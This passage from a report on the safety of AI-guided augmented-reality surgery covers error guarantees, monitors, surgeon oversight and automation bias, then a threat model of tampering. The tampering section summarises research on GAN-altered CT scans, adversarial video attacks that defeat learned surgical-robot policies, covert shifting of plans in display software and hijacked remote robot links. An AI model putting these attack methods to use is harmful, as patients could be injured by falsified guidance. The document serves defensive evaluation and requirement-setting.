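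To guarantee a maximum error rate for a group, a developer also needs enough cases from that group. Showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% takes at least 22 cases without an error. For a rate of 1%, it takes at least 230. Developers will often have too few cases of rare anatomy to support such a guarantee.

Some evidence suggests that group limits still work at unfamiliar sites. The researchers left each country or vendor out of the calibration in turn, then tested on its videos. The stricter rule wrongly confirmed 12 of 238 disputed cases, compared with 49 for the ordinary rule, although many videos counted twice, once for their country and once for their vendor. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one collection of videos and doesn't extend the mathematical guarantee to a new hospital.

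### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate monitor can check for abnormal inputs and outputs, so that the system doesn't have to rely on the model's own confidence. One approach compares each new image with the training images and raises an alarm if it is too different. Developers can set the alarm to go off for only 5% of familiar images, but this doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images it will catch. The monitor may also miss unusual anatomy when the image itself looks ordinary. For example, a CT scan of a patient with an extra artery may have normal contrast and noise, and the model's outline may look normal because it leaves out the extra artery.

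Pham and colleagues' monitor uses 22 measurements, such as the frame's sharpness, the outline's shape and how far the outline has jumped since the previous frame. Among damaged frames, it ranked a bad outline as riskier than a good one 95% of the time. It also worked reasonably well on types of damage missing from its training data. But when the researchers moved it to a different segmentation model, that model's simple uncertainty measure did better than the monitor. A developer who changes the segmentation model therefore needs to test the monitor again.

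Their results also show how a guarantee can fail under distribution shift. They used conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that would miss no more than 10% of bad outlines. The alarm missed 10.0% over all levels of damage combined, but 50.5% at the mildest level. A hospital whose video was usually slightly blurred could therefore miss about half of the bad outlines, even though the 10% figure was correct for the test set. Setting a separate threshold for each level brought the misses back to about 10% at every level. However, it raised false alarms at the mildest level from 12.8% to 58.7% of correct frames, which few surgical teams would tolerate. In practice, the system would also have to work out the level of damage.

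Feng and colleagues use disagreement between alignment methods as a warning. If several methods place the liver in very different positions, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the methods work from the same reconstructed surface. If that surface is distorted, they may all place the liver in the same wrong position.

### Showing uncertainty on the overlay

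Once a developer has a meaningful margin, the overlay can show it. It could draw a vessel as a solid core with a translucent band around it, and leave a stretch blank with a visible warning where the model can't identify the vessel. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) proposes something similar for instruments, with a map of where an instrument may go next.

Such a display is useful only if its error estimates are accurate. A 95% band calculated at one hospital may not be valid at another. The band should also include placement error. If the segmentation margin is 4 mm and the overlay may be 3 mm out of place, a 4 mm band is too narrow, and the cautious choice is to add the two and show 7 mm. In a small operating field, a band that wide may cover most of what the surgeon needs to see. The manufacturer then has to improve the model or accept that it can't guide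 that step.

### Requirements for the AI model

A model that may withhold its answer can avoid errors by never answering, so these requirements limit both how often it is wrong and how often it gives no answer. Deliberately altered inputs need separate tests.

1. **Error near critical structures.** For each procedure, the manufacturer lists the structures the surgeon must not injure and sets a maximum segmentation error for each, based on the error budget. Experts who have not seen the model's output draw the reference. Tests show with 95% confidence that the largest error near the planned path stays within the limit in at least 99% of patients for whom the model gives an answer, for instance in 299 patients without a failure. A missed structure counts as a failure whatever the Dice score, and several scans or frames from one patient count as one case.
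2. **Sites and patient groups.** The test includes at least three hospitals that supplied no training or calibration data. The manufacturer reports errors and withheld answers separately for each hospital, each make of scanner or camera, and each relevant patient group, including patients with earlier surgery or unusual anatomy. For each group, tests show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of patients stay within the limit, which takes at least 59 patients without a failure. The manufacturer lists any smaller group as untested.
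3. **Degraded video.** The manufacturer tests every video model with smoke, blood, fog, glare, low light and instruments that were absent from the training data, at mild, moderate and severe levels. It reports each condition and level separately, with no average across them.
4. **Withholding an answer.** The model can mark a structure or an alignment as undetermined, and the overlay then shows no outline for it and says why. At every test site and every level of degraded video, the model withholds at least 90% of the answers that exceed the error limit. It withholds no more than 10% of acceptable answers, unless the manufacturer has justified a different figure before testing.
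5. **Stated uncertainty.** If the overlay shows a margin or a probability, the manufacturer states which errors it covers and for which patients. The margin reaches its stated coverage at each outside hospital, not just on average. Before using the system for guidance, a new hospital checks the coverage on its own patients.

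## Whether the surgeon can catch a wrong image

If a wrong image passes every earlier test, the surgeon is the last person who can stop it from doing harm, and developers rely on the surgeon to do so. *FASL-Seg* (2025), on a model that outlines anatomy and instruments in surgical video, describes a plan to keep its overlays "purely advisory" and have surgeons confirm critical actions. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, on a guidance system for gallbladder removal, also leaves the final decision about where to cut to the surgeon. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk diagnostic AI, but *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that over-reliance on the machine threatens this principle in practice.

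The gallbladder study gives a reason to doubt that surgeons would catch a wrong image. The participants were trainee surgeons with five or six years of postgraduate experience, who had taken part in a median of 64 gallbladder removals in one group and 81 in the other. Without the AI, they identified the gallbladder's surface with only 62% accuracy. The AI improved their accuracy, which is a good reason to use it, but a surgeon who can't find the surface unaided is also unlikely to notice when the AI marks it in the wrong place.

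### Misjudged depth and hidden tissue

Simple overlays seem to float above the operating field because people judge depth partly by which object covers which, and the overlay covers tissue that lies in front of the structure it shows.

In interviews for *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization*, people who had used a headset to find where tumor might remain in a wound noticed misalignments of only 1 to 2 mm sideways but up to 1 cm in depth. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because a surgeon can compare the side of an outline with the edge of the wound, and often nothing visible lies at the right depth for comparison.

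One possible solution is to track the instrument and show its position relative to the plan. *AR Surgical Navigation with Surface Tracing* (2025) compared this with a fixed image of the planned path when people practiced inserting a brain drainage catheter on a model. Live tracking was more accurate on every measure, and users preferred it. However, both displays depend on the same registration. If the registration is 5 mm off, the live display shows the distance to a point 5 mm from the real target.

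Overlays can also hide what the surgeon needs to see. A solid shape drawn over a liver covers any bleeding underneath it. Wire outlines cover less, but *Augmented Reality in Extratemporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* reports that flat outlines give a poorer sense of depth, particularly for deep structures. The surgical microscopes it describes can show three-dimensional shapes instead, and surgeons can switch off each shape at any time to keep the view uncrowded.

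### What surgeons missed with an augmented view

People concentrating on a task can also fail to notice something unexpected in plain sight, which is called inattentional blindness. In one experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for small growths missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the 20 had looked straight at it.

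*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an overlay makes this worse. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Seventeen used ordinary video, and the other 15 also saw outlines of internal structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. None of the participants had been told that they would pass a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it.

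*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12 of 17 participants using ordinary video noticed at least one of the two oddities, compared with only one of 15 using the overlay. In the video group, seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve. In the overlay group, one noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve. The overlay group steered more accurately, so a test that measured only accuracy would have favored the overlay.

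Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 3,000 such experiments. But Hults and colleagues criticize the design because a participant who spotted the screw might have started looking for other surprises, so the second find wasn't a reliable test of inattentional blindness. The result also depends on how the researchers asked. When they simply asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, only four of the 32 reported anything.

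Three later experiments, which Hults and colleagues also review, give a mixed picture.

| Experiment | Participants | Unexpected object | Noticed without an overlay | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 | 32 surgeons and trainees | Screw or displaced nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, follow-up | 50 surgeons and trainees | Screw | 15 of 25, with guidance on a second monitor | 8 of 25 |
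| Marcus | 50 students and junior doctors | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | 73 surgeons and trainees | Swab | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

In the Marcus experiment, another group of ten used conventional navigation on a separate screen. Only four of them noticed the clip, so ordinary navigation may narrow attention about as much as an overlay does. In the follow-up by Dixon's team, only one of the 50 participants across all displays noticed the displaced nerve.

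Hughes-Hallett's team found no substantial effect of the overlay, but their participants watched a video rather than operating. Participants noticed less when they were busy. Three of the 39 who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. A surgeon who has to steer a camera, keep markers in view and follow a plan is busy too. Much of the harm from overlays may therefore come from the added work, in which case a simpler display would help.

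Moving graphics could add to the distraction. *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (Baldassi, Kohno and colleagues, 2018) points out that motion at the edge of the view draws attention away from the center, and that some moving patterns make visible objects briefly disappear from awareness. The paper discusses these effects as possible risks of augmented reality and did not test them in surgery.

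A review of see-through headsets, *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, suggests placing the guidance beside the surgical view. This also has a drawback, because the surgeon must look back and forth between the two. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* cites a simulation of keyhole surgery in which distraction made tasks take 30% to 40% longer.

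Overlays can also direct attention to something important. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch clips of bowel operations with or without AI highlighting. Two clips showed real injuries to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. Highlighting raised the share of surgeons who recognized these injuries from 23% to 40% in one clip and from 28% to 51% in the other. It made no significant difference to recognition of a pancreas injury in a third clip, and it didn't increase false alarms. One researcher works for the company that makes the software.

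The more worrying figure in this study is that about three quarters of the surgeons missed each ureter injury in ordinary video, even though they knew that some clips contained harmful events and had nothing else to do. Only 4% to 5% identified the injury during the 10 to 18 seconds in which it happened, compared with 19% to 20% with highlighting.

### Following wrong advice

A surgeon may follow the overlay despite seeing evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that this bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A surgeon could drill toward a misplaced target, or cut freely through an area where the overlay shows no vessel. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively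 accept such errors.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from doctors who read images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

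*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a much smaller effect with a real AI system. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 cases, but in 81 of those the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, so the 93 matches overstate the automation bias.

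The AI's mistakes misled pathologists in at least 31% of the cases they would have gotten right. At most 39 of the 120 cases could have started with a correct diagnosis: the 12 that changed from correct to wrong, the 26 that ended up correct, and one that ended up wrong in some other way.

The other 81 cases may matter even more for a safety calculation, because they suggest that the AI and the pathologists tended to fail on the same difficult cases. If surgical AI behaves similarly, the surgeon will be least able to correct it on the patients where it goes wrong. The AI still helped overall, turning 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones and only 32 right ones into wrong ones. But shared failures make the human a weaker backup than the human's overall accuracy would suggest.

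Suppose guidance is wrong in one operation out of 200 and the manufacturer assumes surgeons will catch 90% of the errors. One operation in 2,000 would then have an uncaught error. If surgeons did only as well as the very experienced radiologists against wrong suggestions, the figure would be about one in 370. If they did only as well as the pathologists, who were right in 26 of the 120 cases, it would be about one in 255. Surgeons may do better or worse than these groups, but a manufacturer has no basis for assuming 90% without a test.

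Time pressure could increase the harm from a wrong image. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25% threshold, and in 29, correct advice corrected a wrong estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

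An omission by the AI can be just as misleading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed something. In those cases, radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The surgical equivalent is an artery missing from the overlay, which leaves the surgeon nothing to question.

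Explanations of the AI's output don't reliably help people catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which radiologists saw heat maps of the areas the AI had focused on. The study concluded that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that letting the AI withhold doubtful answers reduced the overall harm but increased false negatives. A surgeon could likewise mistake an area the AI left blank for a safe one.

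Some evidence comes from how surgeons judge written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers about complex heart operations. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive. They had accepted plausible but wrong reasoning more often than they had rejected sound reasoning.

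Long use may also weaken the skill a surgeon needs to override the system. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found abnormalities at a lower rate once they no longer had it. The study's lead researcher suspected over-reliance. A hospital that counts on its surgeons to work without an overlay should therefore make sure they still practice without one.

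### Deceptive objects in a headset

The wrong advice in these experiments resembled ordinary mistakes. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead tested headset content that an attacker might design to deceive. They used everyday tasks, not surgical ones.

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier study of the same general problem, with 21 participants. Manipulated sights and sounds in mixed reality slowed participants' reactions, and they blamed malfunctions for what they noticed. Wang and colleagues replaced the short laboratory tasks with more realistic ones and asked whether people could tell which objects were real.

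Wang and colleagues first held workshops with 12 experts in security and mixed reality, who devised 36 attacks, including some on surgical teams. From these, they derived four kinds of deception. An attacker can copy a real object, add a new one, make an object look like something else, or change only its apparent qualities. The researchers then built an example of each for Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows wearers their surroundings through cameras. The 26 participants thought they were evaluating helpful apps.

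| Task | Deceptive content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Three virtual copies of real blocks, which started an advertisement when touched | All 26 reached for at least one, and 22 of them had mistaken a copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Virtual flowers, pens and fruit that disguised a trash bin, a water cup and a file tray | 22 gave up on the task with the bin, 17 with the cup and 7 with the tray |
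| Shopping | Attractive designs on the expensive item and repellent ones on an identical cheaper item | The designs influenced 22 or 23 people, depending on the product |
| Walking between tasks | A virtual wet-floor sign, folding table and stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one, but only 3 had mistaken one for real |

Wang and colleagues report that the attacks altered behavior in 85% to 100% of cases. The 100% includes people who touched a virtual block out of curiosity; 85% were actually fooled. The 85% for the desk comes from the most effective of the three disguises. The study had no control group without attacks. This hardly matters for the walking task, because people don't normally detour around empty space. It matters more for the shopping task, where participants had to pick one of two identical items and spent no money of their own.

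The deception often worked even when people recognized it. Twenty people knew that the obstacles were virtual and walked around them anyway. One said an obstacle "might be hiding something real underneath". That was a reasonable precaution, since a detour took almost no effort. The shopping choices are harder to justify this way, because many participants based them on designs they recognized as virtual.

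At the desk, 11 people could tell that the flowers were virtual but concluded that the whole flowerpot was fake, never considering that a real bin might be underneath. One participant still saw a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit wasn't real.

No participant initially attributed anything strange to an attack. For example, seven suspected a software bug when they saw the blocks, and seven thought the advertisements were part of the experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cover story about testing apps may have encouraged innocent explanations. The participants were also young, from one university, and only moderately familiar with such headsets.

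Participants rated the obstacles and product designs as more plausible than the copied blocks and disguised containers, at about 5.5 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale. They also gave better usability ratings to the apps that contained the obstacles and product designs. The attacks' success rates were too similar to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the most successful attacks were the hardest to detect. The ratings do show, however, that a smooth experience is not evidence that the content is trustworthy.

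### Which findings might carry over to surgery

Surgeons usually know that the overlay is virtual, because it is a colored shape that someone on the team switched on. They mostly have to judge whether it is correct. The result with the copied blocks is therefore the least relevant, although software that controls a video headset or an endoscope's screen could in principle draw realistic tissue.

The shopping and walking results are more relevant. The shopping result suggests that an image can still influence people who know it is artificial. A surgeon who doubts a vessel on the overlay may steer around it just in case, and in a narrow space the detour may lead toward a real vessel. Altered labels could have a similar effect. In a three-person pilot reported in *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025), two people steered a toy car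 to the wrong building because they didn't notice that the headset had changed the building's sign. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but swapped labels on an artery and a vein would be serious.

The blind spot at the desk may also carry over to surgery. A surgeon who sees meaningless flickering in part of an overlay might dismiss that whole area, including the tissue underneath. A surgical team would probably also blame a displaced image on a glitch. Restarting the software may be a sensible response to a bug, but it won't help if someone has changed the plan.

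### What training, touch and other images can do

Surgeons have defenses that Wang's participants lacked. They have years of training, know many landmarks, handle the tissue, and can order another image. Most of these defenses help least when the target is hidden.

When surgeons reviewed AI overlays on 12 videos of esophagus operations for *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, they spotted unstable outlines and missing or mislabeled nerves and airways. This is good evidence that surgeons can recognize bad overlays when they are asked to look for faults and aren't operating. When an artery is hidden, however, the surgeon can only compare the overlay with where that artery normally runs.

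Touch is harder to fool than sight. Wang's participants found it consistently more reliable for telling real objects from virtual ones, and in open surgery a surgeon can feel a hard tumor or a pulsing artery. But long instruments dull the sensation in keyhole surgery, many surgical robots transmit little or none of it, and no surgeon can feel an artery through bone. The surgeon can touch a bony landmark with a tracked probe and check whether the display matches, but this tests the alignment only at that point.

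The surgeon can quickly compare the overlay with visible landmarks, which will expose a large shift. But *Optimization of virtual and real registration technology based on augmented reality* reports from a navigation experiment that an overlay can match the body from one angle and not from another. *The value of Augmented Reality in surgery* found that errors in a liver experiment became visible from some camera positions, so moving the camera makes the comparison more useful.

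Because of the lever effect, an overlay that lines up with a landmark at the surface can still be off at a deeper target. Checking the overlay against a landmark also can't show the surgeon that the AI left out a vessel.

When the target is hidden, the surgeon's best defense against a wrong image is a second, independent one. An ultrasound probe can show where a vessel inside the liver is now, regardless of what the preoperative scan or the AI model indicated. But if the software uses faulty tracking to place the ultrasound picture on the patient, that picture will be in the wrong place too. The surgeon should therefore look at the original ultrasound image and note where the probe is touching the tissue. Ultrasound works poorly through bone and air, while ordinary X-rays show bone well but most soft tissue badly, so the right check depends on the procedure.

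A surgeon who performs these checks only when something looks wrong will skip them when the overlay is wrong but convincing. The team should therefore perform them at fixed points in the operation.

### Requirements for the surgeon's check

A manufacturer may count the surgeon as a safeguard only as far as tests with wrong guidance support it.

1. **Marked virtual content.** Every virtual element has a color, outline or pattern that real tissue and instruments don't have, and the software never draws realistic tissue. Wang and colleagues note that permanent marks make a headset less immersive, but this is a small loss in surgery. In a test with at least 15 intended users, each user identifies every virtual element in 20 images from real or simulated operations. No opaque element covers the instrument's tip or the tissue it is about to cut.
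2. **Immediate removal.** The surgeon can remove all virtual content with one action without letting go of an instrument, for instance with the foot switch proposed in *FASL-Seg*. The unaltered view returns within half a second in each of 100 trials, including trials in which the guidance software has frozen. Bringing the overlay back takes a separate, deliberate action.
3. **Independent check before irreversible steps.** The manufacturer lists each step that the surgeon can't undo and names a check for it that doesn't rely on the same segmentation, registration or tracking. The surgeon performs the check before the step, and the team records the result. In tests with planted errors just above the procedure's limit, the check reveals at least 90% of them, with separate results for misplaced images and missing structures. If no such check exists for a hidden target, the manufacturer doesn't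 count the surgeon as a safeguard for that step.
4. **Usability tests with wrong guidance.** Intended users, both experienced surgeons and trainees, perform the procedure on realistic models or cadavers with normal workload and time pressure. Without warning, each user meets a misplaced overlay, a missing structure or an outdated image. Only the first error counts for each user, because people are more alert after they have found one. A comparison group works without the overlay, and both groups meet an unexpected hazard that the overlay doesn't show. As *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for diagnostic AI, the researchers record the user's first decision, the system's output and the final decision, and they count changes from right to wrong.
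5. **Credit for human detection.** For each type of error, the manufacturer's risk analysis uses the lower 95% confidence limit of the detection rate in those tests. If 30 of 60 users catch a misplaced overlay, for example, the analysis may assume that surgeons catch about 39% of such errors, not 50%.

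## Tampering with scans, plans, software and network links

Tests with planted errors show how well surgeons catch accidental mistakes, but an attacker can choose the mistake. If an artery lies 4 mm to one side of the planned path, random placement error might reach it in one operation out of 150. An attacker who controls the overlay can shift it 4 mm toward the artery every time. Extra checks also help less against an attacker. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of accidental errors let one in 125 through, but an attacker who knows the checks can look for an error that passes all three.

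Engineers start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access they have, what they want and what the system must protect.

### Who could tamper, and with what

An AI-XR surgical system has to protect the scan, the plan, the live video, the tracked positions, the software and the surgeon's ability to switch the guidance off.

| Attacker | Access | What they could change | Possible effect |
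|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A stolen password, an exposed server or an infected office computer | Stored scans and plans, or whether the hospital's systems run at all | The plan is wrong or missing |
| Outsider on a remote link | The network between two sites | Video and commands, or their timing | The picture is false or late, or an instrument moves unexpectedly |
| Insider | A valid account, or physical access to a scanner or headset | A scan before storage, a plan after approval, or the headset's settings | A wrong plan looks legitimate |
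| Compromised supplier | Software updates, cloud services or remote maintenance | The AI model, the display software or any plan that passes through the cloud | The same error appears at many hospitals |

Insiders are hard to stop because the hospital has given them access. A supplier can be a more attractive target than a single hospital, because one altered update can reach every customer. When a supplier segments scans in the cloud, as Smith+Nephew does for TESSA, the hospital also depends on the security of computers it doesn't control.

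In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) list possible motives for altering scans, including insurance fraud, sabotage of research, extortion and murder. In their extortion scenario, the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. A hospital that received such a threat about its surgical plans would have to distrust all of them.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of tampering with a surgical guidance system. The known attacks on health care mostly steal data or stop hospitals from working. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* reports that hackers, increasingly with help from AI, attack health care more than any other sector. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* describes a count based on news reports and announcements. The true number is probably higher, because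 some incidents that delay surgery or divert ambulances are never reported to the federal government.

Attackers also target suppliers. In September 2026, the Thai news outlet posttoday counted attacks on at least ten medical-device companies so far that year. The consequences included outages, leaked health data and effects on treatment.

These attacks can stop guided surgery without touching the guidance system, because a working navigation system can't display scans that the hospital is unable to transfer. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) reports that an outage at the hospital disrupted records and imaging transfers. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital has not confirmed ransomware or data theft.

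The lack of confirmed tampering is somewhat reassuring. Criminals who want a ransom can lock a hospital's files much more easily than they can move an overlay convincingly. But an overlay moved by an attacker looks like a glitch, and public injury reports rarely contain the records an investigator would need to tell tampering from a malfunction.

### Moving the patient while the surgeon plans

Qayyum and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of tampering with an XR surgical plan, which they call an "immersive surgical attack". The attack targets planning for their example operation, a mitral valve repair. During planning, AI proposes incision points between the ribs, and the surgeon can try virtual instruments through them before storing the points in a report for the operation.

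The team built a virtual operating room in Unity, a game engine, with a patient's chest cavity and surgical instruments, and viewed it through an Oculus Quest 2 headset. They assumed the best incisions were between ribs 3-4, 4-5 and 5-6. As the user selected these points, the altered software moved the virtual patient by small amounts. The selected points ended up between ribs 3-4, 5-6 and 7-8, so the second incision was one space too low and the third was two spaces too low.

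With these incisions, other organs would get in the way of the instruments and block the camera's view. If nobody noticed, the surgeon might have to convert to open heart surgery.

The demonstration shows that display software can corrupt a plan while the surgeon is making it, but not how often this would work. Qayyum and colleagues used a consumer headset and a scene made of purchased 3D assets rather than a real patient's anatomy, and they report no test with surgeons. They call the movements imperceptible, but without such a test this is only their own judgment. They also assume that the attacker already controls the planning platform.

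A surgeon would have several chances to notice the tampering. Two rib spaces are several centimeters apart, and a surgeon can count ribs by touch before cutting. A surgeon who remembers choosing the space between ribs 4 and 5 might also question a report that lists 5 and 6. If the surgeon tried the virtual instruments after selecting the points, the simulation would show that the instruments reached the heart poorly, unless the attacker had falsified it too.

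The attack works through the display software, not an AI model, so making the model more robust would not prevent it. Even if the AI proposed perfect incisions, the software could still lead the surgeon to store different ones. Qayyum and colleagues also describe a simpler attack, in which an intruder gets past the login and replaces the stored coordinates. The two attacks require different protections because only the second changes a plan after the surgeon has finished it.

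### Altered CT scans

An attacker can corrupt a surgical plan by altering only the scan it is based on. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative AI model to add or remove lung tumors in CT scans. The model redraws a small block of the scan to fit the surrounding anatomy.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The software had added tumors to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumors and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumors removed. An AI screening model was wrong on all 30 scans with added tumors and 26 of the 30 with tumors removed.

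Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. When they read 20 more scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of patients whose scans had tumors added and 87% of those whose scans had tumors removed, according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. Both sets of figures are rough because only ten of the scans were fake. Crude forgeries were much easier to spot. When the team pasted real tumors into ten healthy scans, the one radiologist who checked them identified all ten forgeries, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

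The team also carried out such an attack in a covert security test at a working hospital, where they connected a device to a CT scanner and intercepted and altered its scans. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic. The supplier of its image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers generally didn't encrypt it either, because doing so was "not common practice". Some hospitals may have improved their security since 2019, but image generators have also become more capable.

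Mirsky and colleagues tested how altered scans affect diagnosis, but not how they affect surgical planning. In surgery, an altered scan would introduce the same error into every later step. If someone erased an artery from the scan, the segmentation model would leave it out, and a technician who compared the model's outline with the scan would find no discrepancy. An ultrasound image taken during the operation could still reveal the artery.

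### Images designed to fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to see. Qayyum and colleagues cite successful attacks on models that diagnose skin cancer and diabetic eye disease, and on one that segments brain MRI scans. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes attacks on SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model that other researchers have adapted for surgical video.

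The most relevant physical experiments are on robots. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked AI models that control a surgical robot directly from camera images. Such models are not yet in clinical use. The robot's two tasks, both on artificial tissue, were removing a piece of foam that stood in for dead tissue and inserting a suturing needle. The researchers altered the video on its way to the model and ran 620 physical trials with three kinds of model.

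| Change to the video | Success at removing tissue | Success at suturing | Average time before observers noticed | Deviation from the normal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% to 90% | 50% to 70% | | |
| Random noise | 60% to 90% | 50% to 70% | | |
| One fixed pattern | 0% to 60% | 10% to 30% | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| A new pattern for each image | 0% | 0% | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| A change resembling different lighting | 0% | 0% | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

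The ranges cover the three models, each with ten trials per condition. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, but the contrast with random noise is large. In the tissue task, random noise and the patterns designed for each image changed the picture by similar amounts on a standard measure, but only the designed patterns stopped the robot from completing the task. A developer therefore learns very little about a model's security by testing it with random noise.

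Nine students from the laboratory, with no other task, watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when they saw something wrong. They noticed the patterns made for each image partly because these slowed the video. A supervising surgeon might recognize a strange movement sooner, or later if busy with something else.

Steering the robot in a chosen direction was harder than making it fail. The lighting-like changes steered it reliably, but the fixed pattern and the patterns made for each image did not. The lighting-like changes also worked despite both defenses the researchers tried. Compressing the images raised the robot's success rate from 60% to 80% against the fixed pattern, but left it at zero against the lighting-like changes. Training one model on attacked images cut its success rate on normal video from 90% to 30%, a larger drop than the fixed pattern had caused, which was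 to 60%.

The attackers had a large advantage because they knew the model's internal parameters. When Jin and colleagues used attacks designed for one model on another, the fixed pattern worked poorly, but the lighting-like changes could still disrupt the same task. The experiments also involved models that move instruments, not models that outline anatomy for an overlay. A comparable attack might make a vessel disappear from an overlay, but these results don't show how easy that would be.

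For now, the better protection is to stop anyone from altering the video before it reaches the model. An attacker who controls the display computer does not need adversarial examples, because they can change the overlay directly.

### Interfering with a shared session

In telementoring, a distant expert and the local surgeon may see and move the same virtual objects. Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025), in *Just stop doing everything for now!*, tested attacks on sessions with shared objects. Twenty students wearing HoloLens 2 headsets worked in pairs from separate rooms to assemble a picture of a rocket from virtual shapes. In one attack, when a participant tried to move a shape, a different one moved instead. In another, an invisible barrier stopped participants from selecting shapes at a distance. The study assumes that the attacker uses third-party software connected to the session, which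 needs little more than a list of virtual objects or the position of a user's head.

The task took an average of 5.3 minutes without an attack, 6.5 with the invisible barrier and 8.5 when the wrong shapes moved. Only the last increase was statistically significant.

The researchers had told the students about security attacks and asked them to watch for anything unusual, but more than half reported no attack when the barrier was present, and 30% reported one when there was none. A report of an attack was therefore less than 1.7 times as likely with the barrier as without it, so such reports are weak evidence of an attack. One participant blamed their partner for moving a shape. During surgery, a mentor's arrow that moved from one vessel to another could cause the same confusion, with more serious consequences.

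### Taking over a remote robot

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) tested attacks on the link between a surgeon and a robot by placing a computer on the network between the Raven II robot and its control console. The Raven II is a two-armed research system, not a product for treating patients. The 20 participants, all engineering or computer science students, moved rubber blocks between pegs, a standard exercise in surgical training.

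Delays alone made the task much harder. For three participants, the task took an average of 46 seconds without added delay and about 310 seconds with varying delays of up to 0.7 seconds. The times differed widely between people and trials, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The researchers also changed the commands themselves, in some cases swapping the robot's left and right arms. Four of the five participants whose ratings they report apparently noticed. All five finished, and participants adjusted within about 1.5 seconds. But when the researchers combined several changes at random, participants dropped the rubber blocks, moved the arms out of the permitted area or triggered the emergency stop. In surgery, losing hold of a bleeding vessel in the same way could harm the patient.

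The researchers could also take over the robot completely, making it ignore the operator, because it accepted valid commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues thought this weakness was almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix. Their finding is not evidence that today's commercial robots have the same flaw.

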